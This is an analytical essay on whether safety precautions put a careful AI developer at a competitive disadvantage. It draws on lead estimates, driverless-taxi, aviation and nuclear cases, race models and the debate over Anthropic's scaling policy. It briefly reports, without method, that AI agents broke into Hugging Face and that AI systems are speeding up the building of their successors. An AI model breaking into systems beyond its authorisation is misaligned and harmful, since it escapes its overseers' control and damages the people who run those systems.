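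The estimate assumes that Anthropic stops only the pretraining run and continues its other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains why limits on pretraining may achieve little by themselves. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Researchers also keep finding better methods while pretraining is paused, and a company can apply all of them at once when it resumes.

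The 14-day wait is shorter but would have a larger effect, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland's median estimate is that keeping it in force throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of how AI progress might speed up, and Lifland stresses that the range of possible outcomes is wide.

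Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to protect the weights, not to postpone dangerous AI, and better protection could help the company as well as the public. Suppose a rival could wipe out a six-month lead by stealing the weights. If the delay sets Anthropic back the full six weeks, the extra security has to cut the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points to save as much lead, on average, as the delay loses. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work. If the setback is closer to three days, as the AI Futures model suggests, a cut of less than two points would be enough.

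Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected a serious loss.

### How much of the lead do the delays use up?

Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A comparison on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar lead. In a discussion on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), StanislavKrym noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the index when it was released in October, a level that an OpenAI model had first passed exactly six months earlier. For hacking alone, the AISI estimates mentioned earlier put the lead over open-weight models at four to seven months.

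| Anthropic's delay | Length | Share of a six-month lead | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | 9 weeks | 35% | Anthropic's own use, and its partners' |
| Delayed pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 23% | Other research |
| Wait before capabilities research | 2 weeks per model | 8% | Research with older models |

Adding these shares together would be wrong. The limited release mostly delayed sales, and the other two rows overstate the loss because research continues. On these figures, Anthropic could accept its delays and still be ahead of every open-weight model. Abu Baker similarly argues that American companies could slow down for a month without risking their lead over China.

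The lead over American rivals is much smaller. Amodei says that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. The cost also depends on whether those rivals slow down too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, and if so, Anthropic's relative loss was small. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, commented in Fortune (2026) on an earlier change of pace and said he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify across all the leading companies, rather than one-off decisions.

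Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

### The June withdrawal order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers got them back on 1 July. The 19-day interruption was longer than the company's voluntary 14-day wait, and it stopped sales of products Anthropic had already decided were safe enough to release.

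The government has not made clear whether Anthropic's caution had anything to do with the order. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the company was never told the reason, and that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. If the order continued that dispute, the government was penalizing Anthropic a second time for refusing to allow some military uses.

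Concern about the models' abilities seems to explain the export controls better than Anthropic's refusals do. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns. The Pentagon's label remained. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so refusals could not have been the reason for that request. A reckless developer with equally capable models would probably have faced the same treatment or worse. The order against Anthropic therefore looks more like a consequence of being at the frontier than part of the alignment tax, though OpenAI received a request rather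 than an order.

### When the tax is negative

Some safety work makes a model more valuable. Before instruction training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives and often doesn't do what the user wants. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to ordinary models of similar size. Human evaluators even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

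In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that training on human preferences lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but that models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored as well or better afterwards. Today's leading models are much larger.

These gains came mostly from teaching models to do what their users want, which a developer would pay for anyway. Safeguards that stop users from harming other people are less likely to attract customers. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, but they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

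Business customers may also reward a careful developer. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic's share of what companies spent on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. But Menlo attributes much of this to the models' coding performance, so it is unclear how much customers were paying for dependability.

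Anthropic was still at the frontier in November 2026 despite its caution. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on its index, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, still ranked Fable 5.2 first and the new OpenAI model second.

Anthropic might have been further ahead without the limited release in April. The rankings don't reflect the training delay, which affects a model that does not exist yet. If the delay causes Anthropic to lose its lead, that will be visible only when the next generation of models comes out.

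## When does reliability become an advantage?

Anthropic's delays are too recent to show whether caution will make it lose the lead, but a careful driverless taxi company and a hasty one have already operated in the same city, and the hasty one no longer exists.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and did not open driverless rides to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. It still expands in steps, from trials on closed courses to phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

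Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, moved faster. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, Cruise started driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022. By September 2022 it had permits for Phoenix, was working on Austin, and was exploring Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM had told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025.

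It is easy to exaggerate how much faster Cruise moved than Waymo. By October 2023 Cruise had driven a little over five million miles, while Waymo had driven about seven million without a driver. Cruise rushed more in how many places it took on at once.

### Why Cruise failed

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car's software misclassified this as a side impact, according to Cruise, and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

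By the next morning Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, but they showed journalists a video that ended before it. In meetings with regulators, staff tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in the state.

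Cruise's chief executive resigned, and in December the company dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff. The Justice Department and the SEC opened investigations, as Smart Cities Dive reported. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that staff meant to deceive officials. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM. He argues that Cruise certainly misled the public and at some point did so on purpose.

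Quinn Emanuel did not examine whether the cars were safe, so its report can't rule out haste as a cause. There are some signs of haste. The software had no good response to a person trapped under the car, and in August 2023 the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Haste may also have influenced the cover-up. Quinn Emanuel found that executives became fixated on correcting news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact, when the company wanted to expand in the city.

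Cruise's handling of regulators explains the loss of its permit better than haste does. A human driver caused the accident, and a full account the next day might have led to a recall and a smaller fleet instead. The closure 14 months later had more to do with money, because Cruise had spent heavily on a quick expansion and, after the suspension, had to rebuild while Waymo kept driving.

### Waymo's record, and its ban from freeways

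Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so Waymo could gather persuasive evidence on injuries much sooner than on deaths.

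An independent study supports the direction of these figures. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' only in Austin, where it had barely started.

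The record seems to have helped Waymo grow. California regulators let it expand to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco in March 2024, five months after Cruise's collision. From then to mid-2026, its total mileage roughly quadrupled every year.

But on 11 November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of its cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt on Highway 101, but the DMV said that such incursions kept happening after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. This was the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California, according to Potter's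 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo's safety figures could not have settled the matter, because they compare its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets and exclude freeways. The incident also shows a weakness of identical software, since three human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same closure.

The penalty was much lighter than Cruise's. Waymo kept its city service. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problem, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. The penalty may have been lighter because Waymo had a better record and better relations with officials, or just because nobody was injured.

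### Growth and survival

A simple sum shows when a careful company should expect to beat a hasty one. Suppose the careful company grows 40% a year. The hasty one grows 60% but has a 20% chance each year of an accident that ruins it. (The figures are invented.) On average, the hasty company's size is multiplied each year by

1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28

which is less than the careful company's 1.4. If the chance of ruin is only 5%, the hasty company's figure is 1.6 × 0.95 = 1.52, and haste wins. The two are equal when the chance of ruin is 12.5%.

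Averages hide the wide range of outcomes for hasty companies. With a 20% chance of ruin each year, a hasty company has about a 33% chance of lasting five years, but if it does, it will be 10.5 times its original size, against 5.4 times for the careful company. If the careful company has five such rivals and their accidents are independent, there is an 86% chance that after five years it will be competing with at least one company almost twice its size.

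The hasty company has a 51% chance of surviving three years, and if it does, it will be about 50% larger than the careful one. If that lead is enough to lock in customers or hire the best staff, haste is slightly more likely than not to succeed, even though it does worse on average.

The sum also treats growth and the risk of ruin as fixed. A company that expands quickly gathers more data and may become safer sooner. A cautious company can run out of money while it tests, and few start-ups could have waited eleven years as Waymo did. Finally, the sum leaves out the people injured in the hasty company's accident and any damage the accident does to the careful company.

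### Engines over the Atlantic, reactors in Japan

In aviation, a good safety record opened a market. For decades American rules kept most twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case one engine failed, which made many ocean routes long or impossible for them. The Federal Aviation Administration began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. To qualify, the combination of aircraft and engine needed a low enough rate of engine shutdowns in flight, about one per 20,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and one per 50,000 for the 180-minute limit. The airline also had to show that it could maintain and operate the aircraft to that standard. Twin-engined aircraft burned less fuel than the three- and four-engined ones they replaced, and they went on to make most Atlantic crossings.

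Reliability was an advantage here because the regulator had set a numerical target in advance and offered a valuable benefit to airlines that met it. The regulator also counted engine shutdowns, which are far more common than crashes, so a good airline could demonstrate its reliability within a few years.

In March 2011 an earthquake caused a tsunami about 14 metres high, which flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant stood 10 metres above the sea, and three of its reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated three years earlier that such a wave was possible but had not raised its defences. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, but the company had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

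Tohoku's care did not spare it from the shutdowns that followed the Fukushima accident. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and none of them produced power from September 2013 to August 2015. Tohoku's Onagawa plant did not restart a reactor until October 2024. Germany, which has no comparable tsunamis, closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the accident and the last ones in 2023.

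Such spillovers can reverse the result of the survival calculation. If the hasty company's ruin also halves the careful company's business that year, the careful company's figure falls to 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.22, below the hasty company's 1.28. Cruise's accident did Waymo little lasting harm, probably because officials could look at each company's crashes separately. After Fukushima, many people in Japan stopped trusting the regulator that had approved every plant, so an individual plant's good record counted for much less.

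### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with invented characters. In 2024 a Florida mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families then sued, claiming that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm or sent children sexual content. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported in January that the companies had agreed in principle to settle. Character.AI also stopped users under 18 from chatting freely with its characters. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy.

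The accounts suggest that computing costs, more than the legal costs of carelessness, bankrupted Character.AI. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays the chief executive's court declaration. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so computing alone cost more than the company earned. Koebler (2026) reads the filings the same way in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Legal costs contributed, but the business could not have lasted even without them.

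Many AI companies lose money for years, though, because investors keep funding them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that lawsuits and regulators scared Character.AI's investors away. If so, the lawsuits affected when the company failed, and perhaps whether it failed at all. But the company was also losing $8 to 9 million a month and competing with ChatGPT and Gemini, so we can't tell from the filings whether investors would have stayed without the lawsuits and regulatory pressure.

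The punishment also did not fall on the people who had built the product. Both founders had returned to Google by the time of the bankruptcy, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The app will continue under a new owner that bid over $32 million, and Disney is paying $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Together the bids are about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation of $1 billion.

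### The conditions

These cases suggest that reliability becomes an advantage when people can see failures, trace them to the company responsible and punish it before its lead is decisive, and when buyers can tell good systems from bad ones.

| Case | Can people see failures? | Can they trace them? | Does punishment come in time? | Can buyers tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Yes, on public streets | Yes | Yes, within weeks for Cruise | Partly |
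| Twin-engined airliners | Yes, shutdowns are on record | Yes | Yes, no record means no route | The regulator tells for them |
| Character.AI | Slowly, because chats are private | Yes, through the chat logs | Two years from first lawsuit to bankruptcy | Hardly |
| Fraud gangs | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | They have no buyers to lose |
| A rare catastrophe | Only once it happens | Perhaps | No | No |

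Testing can put a seller at a disadvantage if buyers can't tell which systems have been tested. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a tested system and 60 for an untested one, and testing costs 10 per sale. If buyers can tell the two apart, the careful seller keeps 90 and the careless one 60. If they can't, and half of the systems on sale are tested, buyers will pay about 80 for either. The careful seller then keeps 70 and the careless one 80, so each careful seller gains by dropping the tests. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars.

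Driverless taxis only partly meet this condition. American law makes operators report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't work out most companies' crash rates. Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). A careful company can gain by publishing such figures, but passengers can't compare them with its rivals' figures if the rivals don't publish theirs. Businesses buying AI models can compare reliability more easily, because they can try several models on their own work before they buy, and some may already favour dependable ones.

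### Attackers and rare catastrophes

Almost none of these conditions apply to attackers. A fraud gang has no licence to lose, is barely affected by a failed call and is seldom caught. If its yearly chance of ruin is 1%, rather than the hasty company's 20%, its figure in the survival sum is 1.6 × 0.99, or about 1.58, which is more than caution can match. Even when the police break up a gang, others can take over its methods. Reliability still helps some attackers, such as spies who want to stay hidden inside a network, but they benefit from being hard to catch, not from being harmless.

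Even among law-abiding companies, reliability may not become an advantage when the harms it prevents are very large and rare. Suppose haste brings a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and much else. The hasty company has a 95% chance of avoiding one for five years, during which customers and investors would see a faster company with a clean record. By the earlier rule for clean trials, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to show that the yearly risk was below 1%. When the disaster comes, the company can't pay the damages it owes. A careful company may be among the victims, and then its caution never gives it an advantage.

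Regulators can make reliability an advantage even for some rare disasters by punishing their warning signs. The Federal Aviation Administration did this by counting engine shutdowns, and the DMV did it by banning Waymo from freeways over incidents on Highway 101 that had injured nobody. This works only if the warning signs are fairly common and predict the disaster, as engine shutdowns do for crashes. An AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon might give no public sign of it before the first attack, so the warning would have to come from deliberate tests, which a hasty company has little reason to run.

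## Does the handicap defeat the argument for a race to the top?

Where the market does not reward caution, a careful AI developer can still try to change how its rivals behave. That is the hope behind the race to the top, and in Amodei's version it rests on four claims:

1. A careful developer can stay at or near the frontier without giving up its precautions.
2. Outsiders can see what those precautions are.
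3. Staff, customers or governments then push rivals to adopt them.
4. The gain in safety outweighs the extra speed that another strong competitor adds to the race.

The handicap mainly threatens the claim about staying at the frontier, because every delay sets a careful developer back. It also makes copying less likely, since rivals who see a company fall behind because of a precaution have a reason not to adopt it. It doesn't affect visibility. It may even support the last claim, because a careful developer that has fallen behind does less to speed up the others.

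Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He thinks a company in second place still has some influence, though less. A small handicap would therefore weaken the race to the top without ending it. The argument fails completely only if the careful developer falls so far behind that nobody copies it, or stops being careful in order to keep up.

### A race in which safety costs speed

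In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

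A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and that e is 1 (the figures are invented). The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it will give up all its safety if that lets it win, and its score can reach 0.6. The stronger team therefore chooses a safety of just under 0.2, because with any more, the weaker team could overtake it. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is about 80%.

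The winner's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, the stronger team can choose a safety of 0.4, which cuts the risk to 60%. The weaker team could win by choosing a safety below 0.2, but it gains as much by letting the safer team win. If e is 0.2 or less, the stronger team can be completely safe.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When e is 1, the average risk of disaster therefore rises from 67% to 83%.

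Information about capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised the three researchers. If neither of two such teams knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety of 0.5, and the risk is 50% instead of 67%. This complicates the claim about visibility, because AI companies publish both their safety measures, which rivals can copy, and their benchmark scores, which rivals can use to judge how close the race is.

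### When does a one-sided promise help?

The same model can show what happens when a team promises to be careful whatever its rivals do. Suppose the stronger team in the example promises a safety of 0.6 and everyone believes it. Its score falls to 0.2, so the weaker team can win with a safety of almost 0.4. The careful team loses the race, but the risk of disaster falls from 80% to about 60% because the rival no longer has to hurry.

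If there is a third team with a capability of 0.55, the other two still race each other after the strongest team makes its promise. The gap between them is only 0.05, so the winner has a safety of 0.05 and the risk rises to 95%. In this model, a one-sided promise helps when there is a single rival but does harm when there are two close ones. Several American developers are within a few months of each other, which looks more like the three-team race.

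Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn are more hopeful about such promises, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In their 2026 model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and devote a larger share to speed as the number of firms grows. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A firm may also keep racing when it expects the result to be bad on average, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part, and racing gives it a chance to win.

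The Chicago model also shows how limiting developers' access to computing power, which governments often consider, can backfire. When there are few competitors, firms with more resources may spend more on safety as well as on speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The three economists also see merit in a government-backed project that puts safety first, partly because it could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

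*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out the main way a careful company hopes to help, which is to make safety less of a handicap for everyone. We can add this by assuming that the careful team publishes a method that lets each unit of safety lower a team's score by only half a unit. In the example with two teams, the leader can then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4 without falling behind, and the risk falls from 80% to 60%. Neither team has to promise anything. Anthropic's filters against misuse are a real example of a shrinking handicap, since the extra computing they require fell from about 24% to about 1% within a year.

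### What rivals copied

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to GovAI. Anthropic says that some companies now use filters similar to its own against biological weapons, and that the frameworks helped shape early AI laws. This is good evidence that rivals and governments sometimes copy a careful developer's practices.

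Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, since governments might have asked for something similar if it had never existed. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks. Still, officials found it easier to ask for a kind of document that Anthropic had already published.

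The practices that spread were fairly cheap. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards, mainly against people with modest resources who want to make biological or chemical weapons, and found that it could do so alone at a reasonable cost. It does not expect this to hold for later stages. For example, it cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

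Another part of the plan failed for a different reason. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but those results don't show whether the risk is high or low. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It is hard to ask rivals to accept an expensive precaution without being able to show that the danger is real.

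### Escape clauses

Anthropic's first framework had a narrow exception. According to GovAI, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from 2024, was much broader. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate.

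OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might relax a requirement if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

Each clause is reasonable by itself, because a precaution achieves less if an equally dangerous product is already available elsewhere. But if every developer has such a clause, a single careless company can release all the others from their promises. The clauses could deter a company that fears a catastrophe, since it would not want its rivals to drop their safeguards too, but would not deter one that dismisses the risk.

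In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped treating this as an exception. It said that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry. It also dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, because it feared that the least careful developers would then set the pace.

Some promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still depend on what competitors do. The strictest apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff for at most five times the cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

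| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
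| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is missing from Anthropic's list, but it follows from the other three and is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the list does not cover. The promises closely follow the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, since Anthropic will take extra safety measures if it has a lead it can give up or if its rivals take such measures too.

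Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it clarified that it might pause even when it hadn't promised to, and allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it narrowed the test for highly capable models, which no longer counts AI that keeps progress steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Some changes tighten the policy and others loosen it, but none restores the promise to pause.

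### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had always expected the frameworks to work through regulation, and had written about escape clauses from the start. He thinks the political will to slow AI has turned out much weaker than he hoped, and that "overreaching" in such conditions can be harmful. According to GovAI, Anthropic also had another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

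In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agreed that it was better for Anthropic to admit the change than to break the old policy quietly. But he argued that the company had still broken promises that people relied on, in some cases when taking jobs or giving support. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were and called this poor judgement.

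Mowshowitz also thinks the new reasoning could excuse almost anything, because a company can nearly always point to a more careless rival. Under version 2, Anthropic might have lowered its safeguards after someone else crossed a dangerous line, but now it may cross the line first.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the update at first but changed their minds. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. Losing the promise troubled them less because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

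They were more worried that other companies might weaken their frameworks without following Anthropic in publishing more about their risks. They also noted that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei did so in the autumn, though only after AI progress had sped up and AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The dispute matters for the race to the top because a one-sided promise slows rivals only if they believe it. In both models above, a promise has little effect if the company can revise it whenever keeping it becomes expensive. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long period at a significant cost. The six-week training delay in November, which no clause required, partly answers him. It suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept a cost without a binding rule, but rivals cannot rely on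 decisions that Anthropic makes case by case.

The evidence so far suggests that the handicap defeats the ambitious version of the argument, in which a careful company leads others to adopt burdensome precautions by adopting them first. A more modest version still holds, because visible precautions that burden companies little have spread, and a company doesn't have to be far ahead to spread them. Anthropic has stayed at the frontier, but it gave up its most burdensome promise partly to do so.

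### Is Anthropic a careful developer?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

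The charge of racing is the strongest. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI systems were beginning to speed up the building of their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. The charge of acting quietly is less fair, since Anthropic announced version 3.0 publicly and keeps a list of every change. The charge of self-interest may be true without counting against the rules themselves. The Chicago economists point out that firms can want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

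The signatories include Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate AI. They presumably disagree about the remedy, though they agree on the label. Investors seemed unmoved. The sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter.

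The label matters because Amodei's argument relies on recruits who choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and tell its rivals so. If safety-minded people stop believing that Anthropic is more responsible, as some already have, that pressure on its rivals disappears. Benton (2026), who was leaving to join METR, argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Benton also said Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck.

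Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in an open letter published by the newsletter Transformer, urging staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each American company's belief that it must get there before the others. He thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely, so it matters little who does it first. He suggests that people work instead for groups such as LawZero, his own nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

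Bengio has an interest in recruiting staff from AI companies, and he concedes that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. Departures could also backfire. If the most cautious staff leave the most cautious company, less cautious people will make its next decision about whether to delay. But departures could also make the companies compete harder to win such people back, which is the kind of pressure Amodei describes.

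Even people who accept that Anthropic is careful may doubt that it should race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals into both a race towards better safety and a race towards superintelligence. He thinks the safety it is racing towards is still far from adequate. Since Amodei accepts that a company can influence its rivals from second place, Mowshowitz sees little reason for Anthropic to lead.

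Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, that rivals copying its precautions cuts this to 18%, and that each month of lost preparation time adds half a percentage point. Anthropic then makes the world safer only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than four months. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who agree about Anthropic's conduct can still disagree about whether it should exist.

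### Proposals for shared limits

By the autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that no company could solve this alone. In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, similar to the access some bank supervisors have inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

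The evaluators could confirm what a company was doing, so rivals would no longer have to take its word for it. The other steps need governments. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

In November he set out five principles for an American law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of progress. It would let the government block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

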